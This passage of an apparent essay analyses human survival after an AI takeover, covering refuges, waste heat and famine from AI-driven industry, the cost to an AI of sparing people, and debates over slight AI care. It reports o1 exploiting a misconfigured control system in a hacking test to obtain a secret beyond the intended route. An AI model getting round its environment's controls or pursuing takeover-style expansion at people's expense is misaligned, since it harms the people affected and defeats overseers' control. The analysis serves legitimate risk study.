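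Heat is less of a problem for submarines because cold water surrounds them. Turchin and Green calculate that an American Ohio-class submarine, with a crew of 155, could carry five years of supplies in place of its missiles. Even if all the heat went into the water, warming the entire ocean by 12 kelvins would take about a century at a steady 42 watts per square metre, or about six years if industry doubled every year. In both cases, the crew would probably run out of food or spare parts before the deep sea became too warm.

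A settlement in space would avoid Earth's heat. Turchin and Green put the starting price above $1 trillion, and note that the International Space Station cost more than $100 billion and can support six people for about three months. Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to missions that governments or companies would fly anyway. That would reduce the cost, but a settlement that needed regular deliveries from Earth would fail soon after they stopped.

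People would also need a site the AI had no use for. The forum post *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm* proposes a boat on the open ocean, a region without useful ores, or Mars. These suggestions make sense if the AI mainly needs metals. But places with plenty of cold water or ice would suit data centres and power plants for the same reason they suit refuges. Mars would be safe only until the AI's industry spread there.

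### Many refuges and one shared cause

If refuges succeed or fail independently, a large number of them can make some survival likely even when each one will probably fail:

P(at least one survives) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Turchin and Green guess that a submarine refuge would have a 1% to 10% chance of saving humanity, depending on the disaster. For example, if twenty refuges each had a 5% chance of surviving, independently of the others, there would be a 64% chance that at least one group stayed alive.

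The formula fails if a single event can destroy all the refuges. If there is a 90% chance that the planet becomes too hot for too long for any refuge to survive, the formula's result has to be multiplied by the remaining 10%. The numbers in this table are illustrations, not estimates.

| Number of refuges | Chance that any survive, if independent | Chance that any survive, with a 90% chance of a shared cause |
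|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 6.4% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 10% |

With a shared cause this likely, building 900 more refuges after the first hundred would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of survival. Finding a way to survive the shared cause would help far more.

How much it would help to build more refuges also depends on why each has a 5% chance of survival. If each had a 95% chance of being lost to an accident of its own, such as a fire or a broken pump, at least one refuge in a hundred would almost certainly survive. But if the 5% were the chance that industry stopped growing in time to spare them all, and none would survive otherwise, a hundred refuges would have the same 5% chance as one.

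The tournament's argument from scattered populations is strong when a danger has to reach each group separately, and much weaker when the whole planet changes. Industrial expansion is closer to the second case. Having different kinds of refuge would help against some dangers, since an Antarctic base and a submarine are unlikely to fail in the same storm, but they would all face the same heat and the same lack of new parts.

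### Building them in time

Refuges take a long time to build. In 2017, Turchin and Green thought that a navy could convert one old submarine by 2025 at the earliest, for about $1 billion. They expected a purpose-built submarine to take until 2030 and a giant one for thousands of people until 2040.

A conversion takes eight years, which is longer than most of the warning times calculated for industrial expansion. Even if industry doubled only once a year, a navy would have to start the conversion when waste heat was still about a hundredth of the deadly level.

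If industry doubled every week, only refuges that already existed would help. Turchin and Green guess that 35 to 70 nuclear submarines are at sea at any time, but these normally carry only a few months of food and very few women. Baum and colleagues recommend keeping people in a refuge all the time, so that nobody has to recognise the danger and travel there. Few governments would want to pay for that, but it is much more valuable when there is little time between warning and disaster.

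### Shelters that an AI provides

An AI could solve many of these problems if it wanted people to survive. Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research essay that an AI with only a very small motivation to keep people alive might still boil the oceans. It might then keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run copies of their minds on computers. Greenblatt expects a shelter to take fewer resources than preserving the Earth, and computer copies to take fewer still.

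Unlike a refuge that people built for themselves, such a shelter could get new pumps and reactor fuel from the AI's factories for as long as they ran. Because the AI would plan the construction itself, it could prepare the shelter before the heat arrived, and it would have no reason to build over a site it had set aside. But the residents would depend on the AI completely. If it stopped supporting the shelter, they would soon face the same shortages as people in a human-built refuge, probably with less knowledge of how the equipment worked.

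A completely indifferent AI would not build a shelter for people. It might leave a human refuge alone, but only because removing it was not worth the effort. The chance that an AI builds a shelter should therefore count as part of the chance that AI systems care slightly about people. Adding it to the odds of surviving under an indifferent AI would overstate those odds.

The number of people in the shelter also matters. The thousand-person bunker in the December 2025 forum poll would prevent extinction, but it would save only one in every eight million people alive today. An AI that wanted the human species to continue might shelter only a thousand people, whereas one that cared about each living person would have to shelter everyone.

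In other poll options, the AI would keep a thousand people in a space station forever, or freeze people and revive them once the Earth had recovered. Freezing would avoid centuries of food production and repairs, but nobody has revived a frozen person.

### How long the Earth would take to cool

People could leave a refuge only after the industry had stopped heating the planet, for example because the AI had moved that industry into space. How long the planet then took to cool would depend mostly on how much of the ocean had warmed.

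Each kelvin of warming makes the Earth radiate about 3.5 extra watts per square metre. At that rate, a warming of 12 kelvins would fall to one kelvin in about three to seven years if only the top 50 to 100 metres of the ocean had warmed, or in around 240 years if the whole ocean had. Carbon dioxide from burned fuel and forests would keep some of the warmth in for much longer.

If the oceans had boiled away, the Earth would need thousands of years at best to cool enough for them to re-form. Condensing the vapour would release about 3.4 × 10²⁷ joules. At the runaway limit of around 300 watts per square metre, the planet would radiate only about 60 watts per square metre more than it now absorbs from the Sun. If that difference held, the planet would lose the heat in about 3,500 years. But the water vapour would absorb some sunlight, so the difference could be smaller, and if it disappeared,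 the planet would stay hot.

A fast expansion could therefore be easier to outlast than a slow one, if it ended soon. Weekly doublings would leave no time to build refuges, but also little time for heat to sink into the deep ocean. If the AI moved its industry into space soon after overheating the surface, a submarine crew with five years of food might come up to find the planet already becoming livable. If the industry stayed for decades, the planet would still be unlivable when the crew's food ran out.

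Longer waits would require extremely reliable refuges. A refuge with a 1% chance of failing each year, for example, would have a 93% chance of lasting seven years and about a 9% chance of lasting 240. Its chance of lasting 3,500 years would be less than one in a trillion, and even a million such refuges would almost certainly all fail by then.

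## Whether the deaths could stop partway

Most people would not need a sealed shelter if industrial expansion stopped while part of the Earth could still support them. Heat and hunger might by then have killed millions or billions of people without causing extinction. Levin thinks this is unlikely and expects advanced AI to kill either few people or everyone.

### Levin's case for two extremes

Levin relies partly on the argument from resistance, that people would fight until they won or the AI exterminated them, so few outcomes in between would last. Levin adds that complex systems absorb damage until they suddenly fail. In a pandemic, hospitals and drug factories keep deaths low until they can no longer cope, and then deaths can jump more than tenfold. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres may follow.

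Levin also points out that airliner accidents rarely kill about half the passengers, because very few combinations of speed and angle would do so. Similarly, few combinations of an AI's abilities and intentions would kill about half of humanity. Electronics can work in many climates that would kill people, so an AI that reshaped the planet for its machines would probably leave nobody alive. Its power could also far exceed what killing everyone requires, much as people went from destroying Hiroshima to being able to destroy tens of thousands of city centres within a few decades.

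The point about excess power applies mainly to deliberate killing, since an indifferent AI isn't trying to reach any particular death toll. The point about climates is stronger, but waste heat would take the Earth through a range of temperatures before the climate suited only machines, so the death toll would depend on where the warming stopped. However, an AI that removed oxygen from the air to prevent corrosion might have no reason to stop while people could still breathe.

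Sudden failure describes what would happen to one country better than what would happen to the whole world, because countries have different reserves. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (Richards, 2025) calculates how long the United States could feed itself if every crop died at once. Its stored crops, animal products and livestock would last 21 to 22 months if this happened in September, just before the main harvest, and almost 70 months if it happened in December. Both figures assume strict rationing, less waste and no grain for animals or biofuel. Most other large countries store much less food per person.

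Before the food ran out, American factories might replace farming with edible bacteria that feed on natural gas. Richards estimates that this would take about 16% of the country's yearly gas production, 6% of its electricity and $530 billion in new factories. The plan would work only if industry stayed intact, and after a takeover an AI would control the gas and the power stations. An American famine could therefore be as abrupt as Levin expects, but it might begin a year or more after famines elsewhere. If the expansion stopped during that year, the worldwide death toll would be somewhere in the middle, even if nearly everyone had died in some countries and nearly everyone had lived in others.

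### The airliner comparison

American accident records support Levin's description of air crashes. *Survivability of Accidents Involving Part 121 U.S. Air Carrier Operations* (2001), by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates air accidents, covers 568 airline accidents from 1983 to 2000. Only 71 of them killed anyone on board. The table groups these 71 by the share of people who survived, and does the same for 19 fatal passenger accidents that involved fire and serious damage to the aircraft.

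| Share of people on board who survived | All fatal accidents | Fatal passenger accidents with fire and serious damage |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 34 (48%) | 9 (47%) |
| Between 20% and 80% | 6 (8%) | 5 (26%) |
| Over 80% | 31 (44%) | 5 (26%) |

The left-hand column includes cargo flights, which makes extreme results more likely, because on a plane carrying only a crew of two, the only intermediate toll is one death. About a quarter of the passenger accidents had an intermediate toll. In all five of those, something other than the impact, such as fire or drowning, killed at least some of the victims.

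A plane crash hits everyone on board at almost the same moment, whereas industrial expansion would take months or years and reach different regions at different times. It would be more like a fire spreading through the cabin, which eventually kills everyone unless something stops it. The death toll would depend on whether anything stopped the expansion and how far it had spread by then. The comparison with airliners is therefore weak evidence against an intermediate toll, but this does not show that anything would stop the expansion.

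### Where heat would kill first

People lose heat mainly by sweating, which works badly in humid air. Scientists therefore measure the danger by wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (Sherwood and Huber, 2010) puts the limit of survival at about 35 °C, even for someone resting naked in the shade, soaked with water, in a gale. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (Vecellio, Kong and colleagues, 2023) uses a lower limit from laboratory tests on healthy young adults, whose body temperature began to rise steadily at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31 °C in humid air. Around six hours of this would put even them at greater risk of illness or death.

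The first two rows of the table use the lower limit, and the others use 35 °C. The last column uses Balbi and Lingam's formula for waste heat. The table assumes the world is already about 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation.

| Further warming | Where heat exceeds the limit | Doublings of energy use from today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 °C | Many hours a year in South Asia, eastern China and around the Persian Gulf, and a few in parts of the Americas | 7.0 |
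| 2.5 °C | At least a week's worth of daytime hours a year for 2.7 billion people | 7.7 |
| 7 °C | Small zones become unlivable | 9.2 |
| 10 °C | Nearly half of today's habitable land | 9.8 |
| 11–12 °C | The places where most people now live | 10.0 |

Vecellio and colleagues find the greatest early danger in India and the Indus Valley (2.2 billion people), eastern China (1.0 billion) and sub-Saharan Africa (0.8 billion). In the paper's population projection for 2050, these regions would hold over two-fifths of humanity. With 2.5 °C of further warming, Lahore would spend about 1,000 hours a year above the limit, Shanghai 330, Lagos 110 and Chicago 30. South Asia alone would account for more than half of the world's exposure, measured in person-hours.

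Some people in these regions would survive when the heat first passed the limit, because they had air conditioning or because the danger at first lasted for hours or days at a time. But Sherwood and Huber note that billions of people could not afford air conditioning, and that power cuts would become deadly. An AI could cause those cuts by taking the electricity for its factories. Babies, old people and outdoor workers would be among the first to die.

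The table also partly supports Levin. Heat would spread from the first badly affected regions to the places where most people live in only three doublings, or three years if industry doubled yearly and three weeks if it doubled weekly. The gap would be even smaller if the lower limit applied throughout. In Sherwood and Huber's climate model, peak wet-bulb temperatures rise 0.75 degrees for each degree of global warming, so most people's home regions would cross the lower limit about six degrees of global warming sooner, or roughly one doubling earlier.

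People in the coolest places could last another one or two doublings after most of humanity was in danger. A partial die-off from heat alone would therefore require the expansion to stop between about the seventh and twelfth doublings. If it was equally likely to stop at any point up to the Sun's entire output, about 44 doublings away, the chance of it stopping in that range would be 11%. If the limit was instead the 14th doubling, because the machines could not continue on Earth once the average surface temperature was close to the boiling point of water, the chance would be 36%. Neither assumption is well founded, but comparing them shows that how narrow Levin's target looks depends on what might stop the industry.

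### Where hunger would kill first

Hunger might not spread in the same order as heat. According to Stanford's *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*, each degree of warming reduces the food the world can produce by 120 calories per person per day, or 4.4% of what people now eat. Climate Impact Lab's *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* finds the largest losses in today's richer grain-growing regions and in the poorest ones.

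A poor harvest in a rich country could cause famine elsewhere, because about 5.1 billion people live in countries that import more food than they export, according to *Trade vulnerability assessment in the grain-importing countries*. Exporters could keep their grain at home, and rich importers could outbid poor ones for what is still on sale. Many countries also depend on very few suppliers. *Gap between national food production and food-based dietary guidance* reports that some West African countries import 70% of their rice.

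If an AI took the fuel and electricity that farming depends on, harvests would fall even in a normal climate. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates that yields of the four main crops would drop by 35% to 48% once stocks of fuel, fertiliser and pesticide ran out. Losses could reach 75% in Europe, the Americas and parts of India, China and Indonesia. Most of Africa would lose less, but a West African country that kept most of its harvest could still go hungry if its rice imports stopped.

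*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) models the loss of food imports after two kinds of disaster. Most countries would lose 25% to 50% of their imports after a loss of infrastructure, which resembles an AI taking the world's fuel and electricity. They would lose 50% to 100% after a nuclear war reduced sunlight, which resembles an AI shading the planet. In the model, each country's exports fall only as much as its harvests, so imports would fall further if governments banned exports.

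People would also try to leave the hottest and hungriest places, though few would have time to move if the doublings were weekly. Migration could save many of them if the cooler countries had food to spare, but it would also use up those countries' reserves faster. If the American population doubled, a 21-month food supply would last less than 11 months. Mass migration would therefore bring the famines closer together in time.

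### What could stop the expansion

Balbi and Lingam list collapse, an end to growth, and expansion into space as possible futures for any industrial species. An AI's industry could follow any of these paths, but even if it stopped growing, the planet could continue to warm because the oceans take time to heat up. If the industry doubled every year and levelled off when the sea had warmed by 12 kelvins, the warming would eventually exceed 20 kelvins. With weekly doublings, the gap between those two figures would be far larger, so levelling off would not be enough to stop the deaths, and industry would have to shut down or leave Earth.

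If most of an AI's factories moved into space before the seventh doubling, waste heat would kill relatively few people, though lost farmland or fuel could still cause famine. If they left around the ninth or tenth, billions could be dead, but the surface could start to cool within years. If they left after about the twelfth, probably only people in refuges would still be alive.

**Growth meets a limit.** Oil could run short after about two doublings if the AI relied on it. Growth might then stall while the climate was still livable, but the AI would have taken the fuel that farmers need, and hunger could kill hundreds of millions or even billions. A solar-powered industry would run out of land between its eighth and ninth doublings. If it left a tenth of the world's cropland uncovered, those fields could feed around 800 million people at today's yields and diets, and more if none of the grain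 went to animals. Overheating would also stop the machines, but only after it had killed everyone outdoors.

**AI systems agree to cap their heat.** If several AI systems shared the Earth, the heat from each one's factories would warm all of them, so they might agree to a cap if they trusted each other to keep to it. They would choose the cap to suit their machines, and people would benefit only by accident. A cap of 20 watts per square metre, for example, would allow about 6 degrees of warming. Almost all land would stay below Sherwood and Huber's limit, but most people would live in regions that sometimes crossed the lower limit. If each degree continued to cut the food supply by 4.4%, harvests would be about a quarter smaller. Hundreds of millions to several billion people could die, depending on how people shared the remaining food and cooling.

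**An AI might start protecting people late.** An AI that cared slightly about people might still refuse to slow down while it was competing with other AI systems, because even a short delay could make it lose. Once it had won, it could protect whoever was left without that risk. The death toll would then depend on how long the contest lasted, and could range from very few people to almost everyone. This makes an intermediate toll easier to explain than Levin allows, because it doesn't require a finely balanced level of care, only that the contest end while some people are still alive.

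### From mass death to extinction

People would keep dying for some time after the heat or hunger stopped getting worse. People who need insulin or dialysis would die soon after supplies ran out, and infections and childbirth would kill more people than they do now. Without trade, many survivors would also lack fertiliser, spare parts and seed. These losses could raise the death toll from half of humanity to nine-tenths.

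The last survivors would be much harder to kill. A tenth of today's population could feed itself at today's level by farming a fifth of the world's cropland at half today's yields. Moersdorf and colleagues expect roughly that yield without industrial supplies, although they probably underestimate the loss because they had to leave out the effect of improved crop varieties. The survivors would need time to learn to farm by hand, but each would have a larger share of whatever food was still in storage. The human population reached a billion before anyone had antibiotics, so it can grow back without modern medicine.

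A catastrophe would have to kill all but about one in 16 million people to leave fewer than 500 survivors, the rule-of-thumb minimum for a population to adapt over the long term. If their number rose by 1% a year, even a thousand survivors could in principle grow back to eight billion in about 1,600 years, and eight million survivors could do so in about 700. But the total would matter less if the survivors lived in scattered groups that never met, because a village of 50 could die out after one bad harvest or epidemic, and many such villages could disappear this way.

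Recovery also requires a place to live. After 10 degrees of warming, about half of today's habitable land might still be habitable, and people there could farm if the soil and rainfall were good enough. Much of the coolest land has poor soil and long, dark winters, so people driven towards the poles would find farming far harder. If the planet kept warming, even a population of millions would not be safe. Whether mass death leads to extinction therefore depends less on the loss of trade and medicine than on whether the damage reaches the last livable places.

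### Whether powerless survivors would last

Survivors could still die later if the AI found a use for their land. A commenter on the December 2025 forum poll objected that most of its intermediate scenarios were unstable, arguing that people who are powerless, useless and in the way of those in power end up dead. David Denkenberger, who co-wrote the studies of food trade and of farming without industry, replied that humans wiped out their close competitors but show a tiny amount of kindness to many other species that are small obstacles to them.

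The commenter's argument is strongest if the AI keeps growing on Earth, because almost any inhabited place could then get in its way. The argument is weaker if the AI's industry has moved into space or has reached a limit and stopped growing, since survivors on land the AI doesn't want would no longer be in the way. The AI might still see them as a threat if they tried to rebuild advanced technology.

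Denkenberger's reply depends on the AI caring slightly about people, so it offers little reassurance if the AI is completely indifferent. People have also driven many species to extinction without meaning to, often by taking their habitat. An indifferent AI might leave survivors alone for centuries and then clear their land for a new project. If this had a 20% chance of happening each century, the survivors would have about an even chance of lasting 300 years, the period Redwood Research uses to decide whether a takeover has caused extinction.

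## What it would cost an AI to keep people alive

An AI that controlled the world could prevent the heat and the famines, or shelter people from them, but this would take some energy and material and, above all, time. If it meant giving up a tenth of everything the AI would ever own, only an AI that cared a great deal about people would do it. If it meant giving up a billionth, slight care could be enough to prevent nearly all incidental deaths, and people's chances would depend mainly on whether the AI cared about them at all.

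### The estimates

Most published guesses are that an AI would give up a billionth of its resources or less by keeping people alive. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano estimated that an AI could gain between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people than by sparing them. He thought that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's growth by about a month, or by hours or days if AI transforms the world very suddenly.

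Redwood Research expects that keeping people physically alive would delay the AI systems' expansion by less than a month, and thinks a delay of less than a year is very likely. The essay estimates that it would take well under a billionth of what the systems would eventually own. Preserving a habitable Earth, the option that needs the most resources, would probably still take less than a billionth, and keeping people only as computer copies might take a trillionth. David Denkenberger, commenting on the December 2025 forum poll, also expected a delay of about a month, but estimated the loss at one part in a trillion.

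These are guesses about how an AI would run its industry, and nobody has published a full calculation of the delay. How many resources the AI would lose from a given delay is easier to check because it depends mostly on astronomy.

### How a delay becomes lost galaxies

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so some galaxies that a probe could reach if it left today will be out of reach if it leaves next year. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord calls the region that a civilisation can still influence the "affectable universe". An AI that wanted as much matter and energy as possible would lose a little of this region each day it waited to launch probes.

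*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within reach. Machines take Mercury apart and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power more mining, so the work speeds up. If the machines start with one square kilometre of panels and need five years to turn each batch of rock into working collectors, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years. Launchers then fire the probes, each carrying a 30-gram machine that can copy itself on arrival. Launching them all takes only six hours of the Sun's output, even with the design that needs the most energy.

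Probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to 13.3 billion light-years away, about 4.1 billion galaxies in all. At half the speed of light they could reach only 116 million. For the fastest probes, each year of waiting shortens the reach by roughly one light-year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share of galaxies lost is about

share lost = 3 × delay/reach

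with the delay in years and the reach in light-years. A year's delay therefore loses about one galaxy in 4.4 billion. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives almost the same rate, one part in five billion a year. The table uses Ord's rate and Armstrong and Sandberg's number of galaxies, and assumes that each galaxy has 250 billion stars, like the Milky Way.

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Average number of stars lost |
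|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 570 million |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 17 billion |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 210 billion |
| 10 years | 1 in 500 million | 2 trillion |

Redwood Research's estimate implies that a year's delay would lose an AI a fifth of a billionth of the resources available to it. At that rate, a month's delay would lose it about 17 trillionths, which is still very little and falls inside Christiano's range. Denkenberger's figure of one trillionth matches a delay of about two days.

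The loss would be larger if other civilisations were also expanding and kept whatever they reached first. If they were typically a billion light-years apart, an AI could expand only about halfway to its neighbours, and a month's delay would make it lose about one part in four billion of what it could otherwise reach.

### Whether a month is realistic

The length of the delay is harder to pin down. It depends on what the AI does for people and on how quickly its industry is doubling. If the AI diverts a share s of its industry from expansion, it falls behind by

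delay = doubling time × log₂(1/(1 − s))

If an AI sheltered all eight billion people at 2.3 kilowatts each, roughly what a refuge would need if its occupants ate bacteria and it was 57 °C outside, it would use about 18 terawatts, close to the world's present energy use. After ten doublings of the AI's industry, this would be less than a thousandth of the industry's energy use, and if the industry doubled every year, its growth would be delayed by about half a day. After only five doublings, the shelters would use nearly 3% of the total, and the delay would be about two weeks. Building the shelters and bringing people to them would add to this, so a month seems a reasonable estimate of the total delay.

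Keeping Earth habitable could delay the AI by much longer than Christiano's month. The AI would have to stop expanding on Earth after about seven doublings and do the rest of its growing in space. If its space industry was then only an eighth as large as its industry on Earth, it might need about three doublings to reach the same size. That would take three weeks if the space industry doubles weekly, but three years if it doubles yearly.

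An error of this size would hardly change the conclusion. Even if the delay were a hundred times as long as Christiano thinks, the AI would lose less than two billionths of the galaxies it could reach.

### A tiny share of an enormous fortune

The same month looks like a much larger loss in the last column of the table. An AI that gave people a fixed share of whatever it owned might easily part with one sixty-billionth, but an AI that put a fixed value on people's lives would compare that value with 17 billion stars.

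A commenter under Redwood Research's essay describes an AI that cares slightly about people. It counts one person's death as a loss of 1 unit, and a star that it can use for its own purposes as a gain of 1,000. On these numbers, eight billion lives are worth eight million stars, and the AI would lose that many in about 20 minutes of delay. The commenter suggests that such an AI would slow its expansion to save people, but it would let everyone die rather than wait a month, even though it values humanity far more than the whole solar system.

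Christiano's examples of human kindness concern the share of their resources that people would spend on it. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he points out that people would spend much more than that on many minor causes, including the good treatment of fictional characters. This is good evidence that minds can have many weak preferences and act on them, but it doesn't show what people would do if sparing another species meant giving up billions of stars.

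### The sunlight argument

An AI needs some reason to keep people alive, even if doing so takes very little of its resources. Yudkowsky makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), in reply to people who expect to be safe because the solar system has room for everyone. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and an AI that enclosed the Sun would have to give up that share to leave a gap for the Earth. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

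People could offer something in exchange for the light. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. Yudkowsky accepts this but notes that the argument assumes both sides go on existing. It doesn't guarantee that people's work is worth more to an AI than the sunlight they live on, just as horses' work was not always worth the cost of their hay after cars arrived, though they could still pull carts.

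Yudkowsky also argues that at least one AI would want all the sunlight, because a company that built an AI content with a small solar panel in the woods would consider it a failure and build another. Training a system to solve harder problems also makes it more persistent. In a hacking test of OpenAI's model o1, the program that o1 was supposed to break into failed to start. o1 found a badly configured control system and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the secret o1 was looking for. The incident shows that o1 persisted at a task it was given, but it doesn't show that an AI would want all of a star's energy.

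Yudkowsky's argument is narrower than some readers assumed. It shows that even if keeping people alive would take little of an AI's resources, that alone won't save them if no AI cares about them. It leaves open whether one might, and Yudkowsky says that 800 gigawatts would be enough to run eight billion human bodies if something wanted to. Several commenters on the LessWrong version of the essay, *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, accept the narrow point but complain that the essay doesn't address Christiano's case that an AI might care slightly about people.

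Other commenters dispute the comparison with Arnault. One estimates that he has given about $100 million to charity, which is over a million times the $77. The usual answer is that he chose the causes, and nothing obliges an AI to choose people. Another commenter instead imagines that someone founds a company that earns $77 a year, Arnault seizes it and builds it into a giant, and the founder then asks him for the $77 as a pension. That request is easier to grant because people already have the sunlight and would only be asking to keep it. This comparison describes humanity's position better, but it still depends on the AI finding such requests persuasive.

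### Where slight care could come from

**Traces of training.** Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so some concern for people could remain even if the training failed in other ways. Christiano makes this case in an exchange collected in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being "slightly 'nice'"?* (2024). Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and he thinks they would give more than a millionth of their resources to respecting the wishes of weaker creatures. Human preferences are also a mix of separate wants. If an AI's preferences are similarly mixed, he sees a good chance that at least a trillionth of them favour people.

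Yudkowsky answers, as Christiano summarises him, that human kindness grew out of many accidents that AI systems would not share, such as the need to trade favours and the habit of understanding others through empathy. Christiano replies that if so many things can make a mind kinder, other minds probably have some of their own. He takes more seriously the fact that evolution shaped people's kindness before they were very clever, while developers keep training AI systems as they become more capable, which could remove kindness wherever it was a handicap. He thinks this matters only if kindness lowers an AI's score in training.

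**Trade with other civilisations.** An AI might expect to meet aliens who would pay it for keeping people alive, or who would trust it more if it had spared them. In the comments under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares agrees that an AI might plausibly store people's brain states and sell them to aliens. He doubts that this would reassure people who hoped the AI would leave them alone.

Some arguments in decision theory, the study of rational choice, give an AI a reason to cooperate with minds it will never meet.

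- In acausal trade, two parties who cannot communicate each do something for the other because they predict that the other will do the same. Humans who kept control of AI in another branch of the universe might reward an AI that spared people in this one.
- Evidential cooperation in large worlds starts from the idea that a very large universe contains many minds that reason alike. If an AI gives some weight to what others value, that is evidence that similar minds elsewhere give some weight to its own goals.
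- An AI might also suspect that it is living in a simulation built to test it, and that whoever runs the simulation will reward kindness.

Christiano considers such reasons strong when keeping people alive takes so few resources, and Redwood Research notes that a small fraction of these distant parties would be enough. Soares says that evidential cooperation has looked like nonsense to him whenever he has examined it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, finds the case from trade stronger than the case from kindness, but considers it somewhat circular. Humans can offer an AI something in return for sparing them only if they keep control in some branches, so the offer is weakest where controlling AI is hardest.

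The total probability is a matter of judgement. Christiano could accept a chance of slight care as low as 50%, but not 10%. Redwood Research puts it well above half. A commenter on the essay gives no more than 10 to 15%, mostly from aliens, with about 1% from preferences left by training and 1% from trade with humans in other branches. The commenter thinks the aliens would need a very particular kind of kindness, in which a trillion other happy beings could not make up for the loss of humanity.

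### Whether an AI that cared would keep real people

Soares expects that making an AI care even slightly about people would be almost as hard as giving it all the values developers want it to have. The AI would have to keep caring as it became far more intelligent and reconsidered its goals. It would also have to care about people themselves, because aiming at something only slightly different could lose nearly everything of value. The commenter who allows 10 to 15% adds that if developers could get this right, the takeover would probably not have happened.

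Christiano replies that humans evolved to be kind without anyone intending it, so an AI could also come to care slightly about people by accident. The two positions differ on whether developers have to instill this care deliberately. If they do, a failure of alignment makes it unlikely. But an AI could easily have a little of it, even after its developers had failed at almost everything else, if such care is a common by-product of messy learning.

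An AI that came to care by accident might care about the wrong thing, however. Soares compares this to people who decide to protect nature and then remake it so that wild animals no longer suffer. An AI might keep something descended from humanity that nobody alive today would recognise, and he counts replacing people with such a facsimile as a way of killing them. *Niceness is unnatural* supports this worry by arguing that human kindness depends on many details, which a very different mind would fill in differently.

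In his exchange with Christiano, Soares imagines an AI that spends a trillionth of its resources on granting people's wishes. Only the most careful people make wishes that leave them alive and well. The AI also has to decide what it means to satisfy a baby, and whether the baby should grow up. Soares doubts that humans themselves pass Christiano's test. He thinks that if humans met a young alien species, they would want to teach it about friendship before giving it what it asked for.

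Christiano answers that most people who wanted to help a weaker species would ask it what it wanted, learn that it did not want to die, and try something else. An AI does not need a perfect theory of what humans want to know that people object to being killed. He accepts that an AI using a trillionth of its resources to help people might only store their brains, but he sees no need for anyone to die if it uses a billionth. The amounts in the table support this view, since a delay of about five years would use up a billionth of the AI's resources.

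More fundamentally, Habryka questions whether the care would last. After long reflection, a mind might see no reason to favour whoever happened to be alive over all the other beings it could create. He suspects he might reach this view himself. Christiano doesn't believe people would give up nearly all their concern for existing creatures if they had longer to think, and he expects most people would be sceptical of anyone who said they would.

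Neither side has evidence from a superintelligent mind. When a commenter pointed out in 2023 that language models already seemed to care about people, Soares replied that a system can predict how a caring person sounds without caring itself. The argument did make him slightly more inclined to think that an AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them.

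A future in which people survive because an AI cares about them slightly could be worse than death. A commenter on Yudkowsky's LessWrong essay asks why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness would not also have a trillionth part of cruelty or pleasure in power. The commenter might prefer a quick death to living under such a mixture. This objection matters a great deal for how much hope to put in slight care, but it concerns the quality of people's lives, not their survival.

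### Impatience

An AI that cared slightly about people could still let them die if it was in a hurry. The loss in the table applies only to a perfectly patient AI, which values a star equally whether it gets it now or in a billion years. If an AI values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait, a month's delay reduces the value of what it gets by about 1/1,200, which is 50 million times the loss from the galaxies. According to Redwood Research, slight care may not be enough to keep people alive once a month's delay reduces that value by much more than a millionth. A discount rate of about 0.0012% a year is enough to make the loss a millionth.

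Impatience would also make a takeover less likely. Most of what an AI gains by seizing power comes later, so an impatient AI would have less reason to seize it and would be more willing to accept a deal that people could offer immediately. Impatient AI systems would therefore be less common among those that take over. But an AI might be patient enough to plan a takeover over several years and still too impatient to wait a month to keep people alive.

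### Races and wars between AI systems

Competition can turn even a few days' delay into a large loss. If two AI systems each double their industry every week, and one stops for a month to protect people, it ends up about a twentieth the size of the other. With yearly doublings it would be only about 6% smaller. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) finds that when two groups from the same species race to settle the universe and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. The system that paused could then lose almost everything because of a delay that would have reduced what the two could gain together by one part in 60 billion.

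Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason people would die after an AI takeover. Expanding faster gains the systems almost nothing as a group, but it can gain one of them a great deal at another's expense. They might therefore seize land or fuel that people needed, even if they would all have preferred to leave people alone.

The AI systems could avoid this by all agreeing to wait, since none would then fall behind. But they would need a way to check that the others had stopped, and a lead of a few days might tempt one of them to break the agreement. They could also make peace with each other without including people. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that the colonial powers fought each other constantly and still conquered the peoples whose land they wanted.

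### Neglect

An AI might also want people to live but never act on it. Redwood Research observes that people and organisations almost never deal well with tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, even ones that need few resources, because each still takes attention and planning. For example, a company may sincerely prefer not to crush the snails on a building site, but it rarely sends anyone to collect them.

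The essay considers such neglect plausible but unlikely for an AI. A system managing a whole planet's industry could keep people alive with a negligible share of its capacity. Faster growth would make neglect more dangerous, though. If industry doubled every year, the AI would have years to act after the danger became obvious, but with weekly doublings it would have only weeks before there might be nobody left to save.

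## How the estimates change without deliberate killing

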